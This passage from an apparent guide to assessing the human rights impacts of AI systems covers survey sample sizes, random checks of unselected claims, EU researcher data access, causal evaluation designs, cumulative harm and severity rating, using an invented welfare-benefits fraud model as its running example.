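The true gap is 2 percentage points, but the assessor would report about 1.1 because nearly half of the people labelled minority actually belong to the majority. This happens even though the tool mislabelled only 3% of the majority.

Errors in inferring people's group membership can also exaggerate a gap. A tool that relies on addresses is best at finding minority members who live in segregated neighbourhoods, and the agency may treat those neighbourhoods worse. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen et al., 2019) tested this on US mortgage applications. Assigning people to a group when their probability of belonging to it passed a threshold generally overstated the disparity, and the size of the error depended heavily on the threshold. Using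 the probabilities as weights tended to understate the disparity.

Sometimes a gap is so large that these errors don't change the conclusion. The US tax authority does not ask taxpayers for their race, so Hadi Elzayn and colleagues inferred it in a 2023 study. Using one method likely to understate the disparity and another likely to overstate it, they estimated that the authority audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

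Linkage is the best choice for the benefits agency if the statistical office holds the data, because it covers everyone. Otherwise the agency should commission a survey. Inference is a fallback for outsiders who have names and addresses but cannot ask people directly, and they should test it on a sample of people who have stated their own group. Inference works poorly for disability or illness, because names and addresses reveal little about them.

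### How many people to ask

Suppose linkage is impossible and the agency needs a survey. It already knows whose payments it held, so it needs only to ask eligible claimants which group they belong to. The number required in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it is real. For 6% and 4%, the calculation is:

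7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,860 people per group

The agency would therefore need about 3,720 answers if half came from each group. If it drew claimants purely at random, a minority of 5% would supply only one answer in twenty. The formula for the total then divides each group's term by its share of the sample:

7.84 × (0.0564 ÷ 0.05 + 0.0384 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 22,900 people

About 1,145 of these people would belong to the minority. That is fewer than 1,860 because the sample includes so many other people that their rate can be estimated almost exactly. The random sample still needs six times as many answers as the equal one. For a minority of 20%, as in the earlier comparison of held payments, a random sample of about 6,500 would be enough.

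| Rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 4% | 180 |
| 6% and 4% | 1,860 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,740 |

To sample both groups equally, the agency must know who belongs to the minority before it surveys them. Without that information, it can invite more claimants from districts where many members live, or more with a particular first language, and then weight the answers so that these claimants aren't overrepresented in the results. This helps less than sampling from a perfect list of members. Comparing minority women with other women would also require about 1,860 women from each group.

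If 40% of people reply, the agency has to invite about 4,650 from each group. Inviting more people doesn't reduce nonresponse bias, but the payment records provide an unusually good check for it. If 5% of the people invited had a payment held but only 3% of those who replied did, claimants with held payments are underrepresented, and the agency should weight the results to correct for this.

At 80% power, one survey in five would miss a real gap of this size. An agency that finds no significant difference should publish the range of gaps its data can't rule out, rather than announce that it treats everyone equally.

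### Claims that nobody checks

The agency finds out whether a claim is valid only by checking it, and it checks only the claims the model selects. Suppose the model selects 8,000 of the 208,000 claims that arrive in a year, and half of those selected turn out to be wrong. The agency doesn't know how many of the other 200,000 are wrong. If it counts them all as valid, it will conclude that the model found every wrong claim.

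To correct this, the agency can check a random sample of the claims that the model did not select. Suppose it checks 2,000 and finds 40 wrong, or 2%. About 4,000 of the unselected claims are then probably wrong, with a plausible range of about 2,800 to 5,200, so the model caught roughly half of the wrong claims. The agency also uses this estimate to calculate the number of eligible people, which is its denominator. Subtracting the 4,000 wrong claims caught and the 4,000 missed from the 208,000 total leaves 200,000.

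Checking only selected claims can also make a biased model look justified. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, and 5% are wrong in both. Officials distrust the northern district, so they check 900 claims there and find 45 wrong, but check only 100 in the south and find 5 wrong. If the supplier trains a model on these results and treats every unchecked claim as valid, the north will appear nine times as risky. Officials who follow the model will then check more claims in the north and find more wrong ones there.

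Dividing by the number of checks is not always enough to compare two districts, because officials may have picked the most suspicious claims in one and ordinary claims in the other. Amsterdam's welfare model had the same limitation, since its training data could not include what caseworkers had missed in applications they never investigated. Random checks avoid this problem because neither an official nor the model selects which claims to check. The US tax authority has long audited a random sample of returns for this reason.

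The agency must not hold payments during random checks. In the example, 1,960 of the 2,000 claimants were eligible, and holding their money would cause the harm that the assessment is meant to measure. The agency should also mix randomly chosen claims with those the model selected in one queue, and hide the model's score from officials, who might otherwise check the model's selections more closely. Ideally, it would keep paying everyone being checked until their check ends, so that payment status doesn't reveal which claims the model selected.

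Random checks are worth doing, though managers may resist them because they take staff time and find few wrong claims. Without them, the agency can still compare groups' selection rates, but it can't properly estimate its error rates for each group because it doesn't know how many valid claims each group made.

### Access for outside researchers

A company or agency may have all these data and still refuse to share them. For the largest online services in the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers ask the platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. For other data, such as a user's history of personalised recommendations or internal documents, they need approval as "vetted researchers" from a national regulator, as the Weizenbaum Institute explains. Many applications go to the regulator in Ireland, where most of the very large platforms have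 their EU base.

Vetted access is only for research on systemic risks in the EU, including risks to fundamental rights and well-being. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need the data they request. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also expects them to consider first whether public data would be enough.

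The vetted route opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received only 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Regulators were still assessing the applications, and the Commission held the roundtable to help launch the first data requests.

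*If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) is one team's account of applying for TikTok data. The team applied on the opening day and was rejected in February 2026, about 80 working days later, for failing five of seven criteria. The regulator wanted more evidence of the team's research status, independence and data security, and a better justification for the data and time periods requested. Some of this is reasonable, since the data could expose millions of people, but a small charity without a legal department would struggle to meet this standard.

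The public-data route also had problems in its first year, including inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data quality, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. Companies that obstruct access can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in a pilot of the vetted route, still found significant barriers in practice. In Britain, which is further behind, a taskforce concluded that researchers face significant barriers to social media data and recommended steps towards a secure system of access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

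Article 40 will soon matter for chatbots too. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has to comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). A researcher could then apply for records showing, for example, what ChatGPT's search function tells people about contesting a benefit decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the function's 159.1 million EU users account for only part of ChatGPT's use. Conversations about a held payment that don't trigger a search may fall outside the data researchers can request.

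AI companies also publish some usage data voluntarily. Anthropic's Economic Index includes files that anyone can download, showing which tasks people use Claude for and how use differs between countries. In 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. They used first names to estimate the balance between men and women, and found that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. These figures exclude users whose names the researchers couldn't classify.

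Company publications about product use help an assessor estimate how many people a product reaches and what they use it for. They rarely show what happened to those people, and the company chooses which categories to report and when to publish. An assessor can use them to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a product is harmless.

Access rules for online platforms don't cover benefits agencies, so outsiders depend on freedom of information law, the courts or the agency's cooperation. Amsterdam found a good compromise when it ran journalists' tests on its own data and gave them the results for each group without sharing anyone's welfare file. A benefits agency could do the same for researchers.

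### Countries with few official statistics

Many countries lack the statistics that these methods require. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals have 231 separate indicators. *Indicators and Data for Human Rights and Sustainable Development* (Thornberry and Mendive) reports that 97 of them have an agreed method but countries do not regularly produce the data. Some countries don't publish their statistics. International surveys provide some of the missing data, but the Demographic and Health Surveys, a main source on health in poorer countries, lost their US government funding in 2025.

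A small survey can detect serious harm if the difference between groups is large. Telling a rate of 12% from a rate of 4% takes about 180 people per group. If there is no list of residents, the survey team can divide a map into small areas, choose some at random, list the homes in each and choose among those at random. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so this design might need twice as many people as a simple random sample. Telephone surveys are cheaper but miss people without phones, who tend to be poorer and are more often women.

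National human rights institutions, the independent state bodies that monitor human rights, can also provide data. Thornberry and Mendive say these institutions produce their own data, drawing on complaint files among other sources, and encourage them to work with statistical offices. Complaint files can't be used to calculate rates, but they may be the only written record of evictions or refused benefits in a region that no survey has covered.

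Newer sources, such as mobile phone records, can partly make up for missing official data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no register of household incomes, so it used a model that estimated poverty from phone records. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022), who worked on the project, compared the people the model selected with household survey data. The model wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. It would have left out 9% to 35% more than a method based on a complete register of households, which Togo did not have.

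Those surveys were essential because people without a phone are absent from phone records. The model can't assess them, and a check that uses only phone data won't count them as errors. Where official statistics are limited, an agency should therefore set aside money for a household survey before it launches an AI system. The survey will probably cost more than any other part of the assessment, but it may be the only source that includes people missing from the system's data.

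## Telling the system's effect from everything else

Suppose surveys find that 8% of claimants were skipping meals before an agency introduced an AI system, and 11% were a year later. The system may have caused this increase, but food prices may also have risen. To isolate the system's effect, the assessor has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened over the same year without the system. The system's impact is the difference between the counterfactual and what happened. If 10% of claimants would have been skipping meals anyway, the system accounts for one percentage point of the three-point rise.

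Assessors can't observe the counterfactual. If an official holds a claimant's payment, nobody can see how she would have fared had it arrived on time. Assessors therefore use other people, other places or earlier periods for comparison. They also have to decide what the organisation would have done without the system. The hypothetical benefits agency would still have checked claims, so the assessor should compare the model with the officials' own choices.

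Technical tests of a model don't compare outcomes with and without it. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), an annex to the UK government's evaluation manual, excludes benchmarks for this reason. It describes them as useful background for an impact evaluation, which also needs broader evidence. One of its examples, according to Global Government Forum's *New guidance issued to help UK government departments evaluate AI's impact*, is whether an AI system that assesses grant applications has made rejections more accurate. To find out, the evaluator needs to know how accurate the rejections would have been without the system.

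### Four designs, from strongest to weakest

Frontier Economics advises evaluators to consider experiments first and rule out those that are not feasible or appropriate. The table starts with experiments and ends with the design that requires the strongest assumptions.

| Design | Stand-in for the counterfactual | Main assumption | Sign that the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomised trial** | People or offices that a lottery left without the system | The groups differ only by chance, and the system does not affect the comparison group | The groups differ markedly at the start, or more people drop out of one |
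| **Staggered rollout** | Offices still waiting for the system | An office's start date has nothing to do with how its results would have changed anyway | Results shift in an office before the system arrives |
| **Comparison of similar places** | Places without the system | Both sets of places would have changed by the same amount | They were already moving apart in earlier years |
| **Before and after** | The same place at an earlier date | Nothing else would have changed the results | Results were already rising or falling, or also changed in places without the system |

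The benefits agency could run a trial in which it randomly chooses which offices get the model. Randomizing individual claims would give a more precise answer, but claims in the same office share investigators, so a surge of claims selected by the model could delay the others. To separate the model's effect from that of the payment hold, the agency could also keep paying a random half of the claims selected for a check until the check ends, then compare how many people in each half missed meals or rent.

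Some people will object that a lottery exposes claimants to harm without their consent. This objection to the first lottery is weaker if the agency would otherwise introduce the model everywhere at once, because that would expose more people than the trial does. If the agency already has good evidence that holds cause hunger, it should skip the second lottery and keep paying everyone.

In a staggered rollout, every office eventually gets the system, which managers often find easier to accept. Ideally the agency draws lots for the order. The main mistake is to compare offices that start later with offices that already have the system. Suppose the model adds 1 percentage point to an office's rate of wrongly held payments in its first year and 3 points by its second, as staff come to rely on it. Office A starts in year one and office B in year two. Between those years the rate rises by 2 points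 in A and 1 in B. An assessor who compares B with A would conclude that the model lowered B's rate by a point, although it raised the rate in both. The agency should keep some offices waiting until the end of the study and use only those for comparison.

Before-and-after comparisons are especially misleading when an organisation introduces a system where things are going badly. If it starts with the offices that made the most mistakes last year, some of them will have had an unlucky year and would have improved anyway, but their improvement will look like an effect of the system. Monthly figures for the two or three years before the launch help, because they show whether a change began when the system arrived or was already under way.

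### A pilot in the benefits case

Suppose the agency tries the model in some of its offices for a year and tracks its lead indicator, the share of eligible claimants whose payment it held. The starting rates here are unrelated to those in earlier examples.

| Wrongly held payments | Year before | Pilot year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot offices | 2.0% | 4.1% | +2.1 points |
| Other offices | 2.1% | 2.5% | +0.4 points |

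The rate also rose in offices without the model, perhaps because a new rule made officials everywhere ask for more documents. The assessor subtracts that rise:

(4.1 − 2.0) − (2.5 − 2.1) = 1.7 percentage points

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. If the system went national and had the same effect everywhere, another 3,400 people a year (1.7% of the 200,000 eligible) would wrongly have a payment held. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 4,200.

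The result holds only if the rate in the pilot offices would also have risen by 0.4 points without the model. The assessor can check this against older records. Suppose that two years before the pilot the rate was 1.5% in the pilot offices and 2.1% elsewhere. That would mean the rate in the pilot offices was already rising by half a point a year, while the rate elsewhere was flat. If that trend had continued, the model's effect would be nearer 1.2 points, or 2,400 people. The assessor can also run the same calculation on a benefit that the model doesn't score. An apparent effect there would suggest that something else happened in the pilot offices, such as a change of management.

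The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of offices than on the number of claimants, because claimants at the same office share managers and a local economy. Suppose the yearly change in the rate has a standard deviation of 1 point between offices. With 10 pilot offices and 40 others, the margin of error is about 0.7 points (1.96 × √(1/10 + 1/40)), so the plausible range is 2,000 to 4,800 people. With two pilot offices and 48 others, it would be 600 to 6,200, even if those two offices handled many thousands of claims.

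The figure of 3,400 is also a net increase. Without the model, officials in the pilot offices would have held payments for about 2.4% of eligible claimants, but not necessarily the same people the model selects. If the model selects all of those people, it adds another 1.7%. If it selects none of them, the full 4.1% it selects would otherwise have received their money on time. Nationally, then, between 3,400 and 8,200 people a year would have a payment held because of the switch. The agency could narrow this range by having officials write down which claims they would pick before they see the model's choices. A human rights assessment needs the number of people affected as well as the net increase, because paying one claimant on time does not make up for wrongly stopping another's payment.

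Finally, the national projection assumes that the pilot offices are typical. If their managers volunteered, or the supplier's engineers were available all year to fix problems, the model may do more harm in other offices.

### How much of the research can show cause and effect

There may be little evidence of an AI application's effects even when much research has been published on it. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52, about 3%, met their standard for strong causal evidence.

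Many of the other papers were descriptive studies or reviews, not designed to estimate an effect. The 868 papers added since the previous edition included 201 randomised trials or quasi-experiments (studies that compare groups without assigning them at random), but only 32 of these met the standard. Some of the other 169 may have been well designed, because a language model did the first screening and may have rejected good papers, and the researchers who read the remaining 97 also judged whether they were relevant.

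AI seemed to help students more when they used it to understand new material than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, noted that almost all the more promising uses came with caveats. In one exploratory analysis, US college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better ones while they had access to it, but not when they later wrote without it. An assessor who marked only the first essays would have reported a benefit to education. Students also often reported a better learning experience when they had learned no more than the comparison group, so their reports alone would not have shown whether the tool improved learning.

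### Small average effects

Social effects of AI systems are often small on average, and small effects take very large studies to detect. For an outcome on a continuous scale, such as a well-being score, the number of people needed in each arm of a trial is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial needs about 390 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.05, similar to those in the largest trial of leaving social media, it needs about 6,300 per arm. Most pilots are far too small to detect effects that small, because halving the effect quadruples the sample required.

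An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is probably negligible for a typical user, but it may matter across a large population. Suppose well-being scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the 10.0% of people with the lowest scores have a condition such as depression. If a product lowers everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, the share of people below the same cut-off rises to 10.9%. Among 10 million users, that is about 90,000 more people with the condition.

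This calculation assumes that the product affects everyone equally. The same average effect could come from a fall of a full standard deviation in 5% of users' scores and no change in the other 95%. If that 5% is a cross-section of users, about 11.4% of all users end up below the cut-off, an increase of 145,000 people. If instead they all had the condition already, the number of cases doesn't change, but those 500,000 people become much more ill.

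It matters a great deal for human rights whether the product has a slight effect on everyone or severely harms half a million people. A slight effect calls for a change to the product as a whole, and assessors may reasonably debate whether it limits anyone's rights. Severe harm is easier to recognise as a rights problem and may call for protection aimed at the people harmed. Assessors should therefore publish how many people got much worse in each arm of the trial, along with the average. Some people get much worse without the product too, so only the difference between the arms counts as the product's effect.

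Concentrated harm is easier to detect if the assessor knows which group to test. A trial confined to people whose scores fall by a full standard deviation would need only about 16 people per arm. But the assessor has to name the group before seeing the results, because testing 20 unaffected groups at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average.

A very large sample doesn't make up for a weak study design. A company with 10 million users can measure a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in an indicator almost exactly and still not know whether its new feature or the start of winter caused it. A slight difference in who drops out of the study can also produce a change this small.

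### Diffuse impacts

A diffuse impact is spread thinly over many people or a long time, and it often has several causes. Such impacts are hard to attribute to the system, partly because they are small and partly because they tend to break the assumptions behind the four designs.

An AI system can affect people who never use it, including those in the comparison group. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 1,000 jobs, and a lottery gives half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Employers hire 600 people with the tool and 400 without it. The trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points in the hiring rate, but every extra job would otherwise have gone to someone in the comparison group, and giving everyone the tool would not create more jobs. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence. Measuring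 only the teachers' workload would have missed this effect.

The benefits pilot could have a similar problem. If pilot offices borrow investigators from neighbouring offices to handle the extra checks, those neighbours will hold fewer payments than they otherwise would. Suppose the increase in the other offices would have been 0.8 points, instead of 0.4, with a full staff. The model's effect in the pilot offices would then be 1.3 points, not 1.7. The assessor can check for this by comparing neighbouring offices with distant ones, or avoid most of it by assigning whole regions.

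Several systems may also act on the same people. *Phase 3* of the Danish Institute for Human Rights' guidance (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) gives an example in which a biased algorithm refuses someone credit. The refusal lowers the person's score in connected systems, which makes insurance harder to get, and being uninsured then counts against them when they apply for a job. Assessing each system separately would miss most of this harm.

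Separate assessments can miss cumulative harm even when each is accurate. Suppose five employers each use a hiring model that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the models make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five employers buy the same model and it gives each applicant the same result every time, the chance is 2,000 in 10,000. Each employer would report a 20% error rate in both cases, so somebody has to follow applicants from one employer to the next to find the difference.

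Some effects take so long to appear that researchers stop measuring first. Some US studies in the Stanford review found that learning gains lasted three days to a week, but the review found no evidence on whether AI tools produce long-term gains. To detect slow effects, an organisation can keep a small, randomly chosen group off the system for several years, but only if this doesn't deny the group something it is entitled to.

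By then, the supplier may have replaced the model several times. A trial of last year's version is evidence about the current one only if the features that caused the effect have stayed the same. The assessor should record which version each person encountered and repeat a short trial after major updates. The Council of Europe also notes in its HUDERIA guidance that changes in policy, behaviour or how officials record data can alter a system's impact, even if the software stays the same.

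For widely used products, there may be no unexposed group left. People who have never used a chatbot in 2026 differ from everyone else in too many ways for a fair comparison. Researchers can pay randomly chosen users to stop, as in the well-being trials, though this measures the effect of quitting. They can also compare activities that the technology affects to different degrees. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose study is in the Stanford review, used data from a maths platform whose practice problems contained either text or graphs. Students could easily paste the text problems into ChatGPT, but not the graphs. The study compared the same students' work on both types. After ChatGPT's release, they spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. This design assumes that results on the two types would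 have changed in the same way without ChatGPT. It would be harder to repeat now that chatbots can read a graph from a photograph.

### HUDERIA's questions on cumulative impacts

The Council of Europe includes three "big picture" questions about cumulative impacts in HUDERIA. The team considers whether the system could:

- contribute to wider harm when it operates alongside other systems with similar functions;
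- reproduce or reinforce long-standing historical harm, with knock-on effects for the people concerned;
- add to wider harm, for example to the environment or public health, in combination with other systems that have similar impacts.

The three questions cover the right subjects, which few companies would raise unprompted. But a team can answer "possibly" to all of them without collecting any data. The questions don't specify which other systems to include, how many people encounter more than one of them, over what period to add up the effects, or how to work out one system's share. The team will usually have records only from its own system, so it may be unable to answer with a figure.

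The benefits agency could start by counting the people affected by both its own system and another one. Suppose it holds payments for 4% of its 200,000 eligible claimants in a year, and a housing authority's model flags 5% of the 200,000 for possible eviction. If the two were unrelated, about 400 people would experience both. If matched records show 2,400, the overlap is far larger than chance would explain. This doesn't prove that one decision led to the other, since people with little money are more likely to have trouble with both. The assessor could then check which decision came first, and whether eviction flags rise more after a hold than they do for similar claimants who were paid. Both authorities would need a legal basis for matching the records.

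Kernell and Veiberg recommend that companies share their assessment findings with others whose products affect the same people, because reducing cumulative harm usually takes a coordinated response. They also warn that a company may disclaim responsibility because its own contribution is small. No single company has much reason to pay for the measurement, so a regulator or statistical office is better placed to do it.

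### Estimating effects before deployment

Before a system is in use, the assessor can only predict its effects. The easiest evidence to get comes from similar systems elsewhere. This evidence is most useful when the other system makes the same kind of decision, replaces the same kind of process, and has the same consequences for the people it selects. For example, if another agency keeps paying people while it checks the claims its model flags, the assessor can learn little from it about the harm caused by holding payments.

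Published summaries of such evidence need checking too. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of studies that combine earlier results on AI in education. All 39 were positive, but the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Reading the two or three original studies closest to the planned system is safer than counting favourable reviews.

Scenarios help assessors anticipate harms that have no precedent. Kernell and Veiberg include a method called futures thinking, from the consultancy BSR. The team picks a plausible development, lists its immediate consequences and then the consequences of those, checks them all against a list of human rights, and thinks of ways to prevent the harm. The benefits agency might imagine that landlords start asking applicants whether the agency has ever held their payments. Honest claimants whose payments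 had been held would then struggle to rent a home, and others might stop claiming benefits so that they never have a hold on record. The agency could respond by deleting the record of any hold that ends in the claimant's favour. The exercise identifies harms to watch for but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

To estimate the size of the effect, the agency can run the model on incoming claims without acting on the results. Suppose the model selects 2,000 claims in three months. Officials check a random 400 of them while payments continue, and find that 200 are valid. If the agency had held payment on all 2,000, it would have held about 1,000 valid claims. The agency can use the holds its officials already impose to estimate what share of people fall behind on rent during a hold. If that share is between 10% and 40%, holding those 1,000 claims would put 100 to 400 people in arrears every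 three months. This test can't show whether officials will overrule the model or whether claimants will give up, because nobody is responding to its decisions yet.

Only a pilot shows how staff and claimants react. The Council of Europe describes gradual introduction as a way to reduce harm, because the organisation can find problems before they reach everyone. But a pilot still harms the people in it. If the pilot offices have 20,000 eligible claimants and the effect is 1.7 percentage points, an extra 340 people have their payments held. The agency should therefore decide in advance what result would end the pilot, check the figures monthly, and have emergency payments ready from the first day. Some effects, such as a national backlog of appeals, appear only at full scale, so the agency should keep measuring after the pilot.

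### Causation and responsibility

Under the UN Guiding Principles, whether a company has to put a harm right depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is only directly linked to it. Even a perfect estimate of the model's effect would therefore not be enough to determine who has to do so. The table gives an example of each category from the UN's interpretive guide and an AI example from Kernell and Veiberg.

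| Involvement | General example | AI example | Is the company expected to help provide a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causing** | A factory is the main source of pollution in a community's drinking water | A property company ranks job candidates with an algorithm that recommends only men from the ethnic majority | Yes |
| **Contributing** | A company markets sugary food to children, with an impact on obesity | A developer sells a hiring algorithm without warning buyers of discrimination risks it knew about | Yes |
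| **Directly linked** | Clinics use a company's scanners to identify female foetuses for abortion | Police buy a body language recognition product off the shelf, and wrongful arrests of minorities increase | No, but it should use its influence to prevent a recurrence |

A company's advertising counts as a possible contribution to child obesity even though nobody could prove that it made a particular child obese. The category depends on what the company did as well as on the size of its effect. The principles also cover potential harm, so a company can't wait for a significant trial result before it acts. A court hearing a claim for compensation may well require stricter proof of causation under national law.

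Kernell and Veiberg describe the three categories as points on a continuum and warn against letting arguments over the exact category delay action. A company's category can also change over time. If the benefits agency lowers the model's threshold against the supplier's advice and wrongly held payments rise, the supplier is probably only linked to the harm at first. If it learns of the problem and keeps maintaining the model without trying to address it, it may become a contributor, because the Guiding Principles count failures to act as part of a company's activities. It would be a contributor from the start if it had recommended the low threshold while knowing how many valid claims the model would select. The B-Tech Project, a UN project on technology companies, confirms in *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use* that a company can contribute to harm that someone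 else does with its product.

The agency still has its own human rights obligations when it buys the model from a company, and they extend beyond the harm that the pilot attributes to the model. In the pilot offices, 4.1% of eligible claimants had a payment held, and about 2.4% would have had one held without the model. The agency should use the estimated difference of 1.7 percentage points to decide whether to keep the model, not to limit how many people it compensates. It owes every eligible claimant whose payment was held the money and an explanation. Claimants don't need to show that the model caused the hold, and none of them can tell whether it did.

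## Rating severity and deciding what to do

Compensation deals with harm that has already happened. The benefits agency also has to judge how bad each impact is, so that it can decide whether to keep the model and what to fix first. It cannot add up its measurements because they are in different units, such as weeks without money and percentage-point gaps between groups. Assessors usually convert them into a few levels, such as low, medium, high and very high.

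### From measurements to levels

The assessor should rate each right separately and define each severity level in writing before seeing the results. Otherwise managers can adjust the meaning of "high" to suit the findings. The table shows possible definitions for the right to an adequate standard of living. In the invented case, the agency held payments for 4,000 eligible people, and the last column gives the estimated number of people the hold put at each level.

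| Level | Worst effect of the hold on the person | Eligible claimants |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Inconvenience, but no new debt and no essentials missed | 2,000 |
| **Medium** | Borrowed money or paid a bill late, and recovered within three months | 1,000 |
| **High** | Went without food, heating or medicine | 960 |
| **Very high** | Lost their home or suffered lasting damage to their health | 40 |

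The agency should rate this impact as very high because 40 people suffered harm that it cannot fully undo. It should publish the numbers beside the rating, since "very high" alone could mean 40 people or 4,000.

### Multiplication, matrices and severity first

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not explain how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare several methods. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each harmful event by its severity s and adds the results:

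expected risk = P₁ × s₁ + P₂ × s₂ + …

Multiplying a harm's severity by its likelihood works badly for rights because a grave but unlikely harm can get the same score as a trivial one. On a severity scale from 0 to 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst harm scores 0.1, the same as an annoyance with a severity of 0.1 that is certain to happen. The method works well for an insurer because its losses are all in money and average out over many customers.

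Assessors who lack real quantities sometimes multiply the numbers of the severity and probability levels instead. An impact with severity 4 and probability 1 then scores 4, while one with severity 2 and probability 3 scores 6 and appears worse. But these numbers show only the order of the levels. Relabeling the four severity levels as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 keeps the same order but changes the scores to 1,000 and 30, which reverses the ranking.

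A matrix avoids this arithmetic. The team agrees on a result for every pair of levels, as in this example:

| Severity | Low probability | Medium probability | High probability | Very high probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |

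Here the grave but unlikely impact is rated high and the other medium. Somebody still had to choose the rating for each cell, but outsiders can see that choice and dispute it. The main weakness of a matrix is that it is coarse, so two impacts in the same cell may differ tenfold in the number of people they affect.

In a severity-first method, the assessor first rates severity alone, then estimates probability only for impacts above a set severity threshold. Gasiola and colleagues also describe the reverse order and show that it can produce a different list of serious risks. If the benefits agency looked only at common effects, it would probably drop eviction before finding out how often a hold leads to eviction. Starting with severity also saves work, because estimating probability often takes a lot of effort.

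Ranking impacts by severity first is the best method for a human rights assessment, and it fits the UN Guiding Principles. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreparable if it delayed. With this method, an assessor could overlook slight harm to millions of people, so the number affected has to count towards severity, as it does in the Guiding Principles. Probability matters only for harm that may still happen. The 40 people in the table have already lost their homes or their health, so the agency should not lower the rating because such losses are rare.

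### The Commission's ethics note and HUDERIA

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rating method in the ethics advice that Mantelero wrote for the European Commission in May 2026. Researchers rate the impact on each right as low, medium, high or very high. They consider the harm's probability and gravity, the number of people exposed to it and the effort needed to undo it. They do not convert the levels into numeric scores or average them across rights.

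The note advises applicants for EU research funding and states that it is not official EU guidance, so a benefits agency has no duty to follow it. Rijo also found signs that the note is dated, since it cites only the original AI Act and its web sources were last accessed in May 2024. But the rating method does not depend on the parts of the Act that have changed since then.

A more serious problem is how an assessor chooses between "medium" and "high". Mantelero's earlier work relies on experts to make this choice. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, accept that experts are necessary but object that these experts have no detailed guidance on how to grade an impact. Many methods define severity with near-synonyms such as "gravity" or "magnitude". Two experts are more likely to reach the same rating if the definitions are based on observable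 events, such as going without food.

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA guidance lets users choose how to combine severity and probability, so two agencies could follow it when assessing the same model and reach different ratings. Readers can compare the results only if each agency publishes its method.

### Why averaging misleads

Averaging ratings across rights can hide a grave impact. Suppose an assessor rates a system's impact on five rights as 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, where 4 means very high and 1 means low. The average is 1.6, between low and medium. A second system rated 2 on all five rights averages 2.0 and looks worse, although none of its impacts is grave.

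Averaging also lets an assessor lower the score by adding rights that the system barely affects. If the assessor of the first system adds five such rights, each rated 1, the average falls to 1.3, even though the people who suffered the grave impact are no better off.

The same thing can happen within a single right. If the agency numbers the levels in its standard-of-living table from 1 to 4, the average for the 4,000 people is 1.76, which rounds to medium. That average hides the 1,000 people who went without essentials or suffered something worse.

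Using the highest rating as the overall result avoids these problems, but a system rated 4 on all five rights would get the same result as one rated 4 on a single right. The assessor should publish all five ratings and use the highest to determine how urgently the organisation has to act.

### Rating the benefits case

The next table shows ratings for the invented model's first year and the predicted ratings if the agency kept paying people during checks. In this example, 40,000 of the 200,000 eligible claimants belong to a minority. The agency held payments for 3% of minority claimants (1,200 people) and 1.75% of the others (2,800 people).

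| Right | Evidence | Rating | If payments continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social security** | 4,000 eligible people waited an average of six weeks for money they were owed | High | Low |
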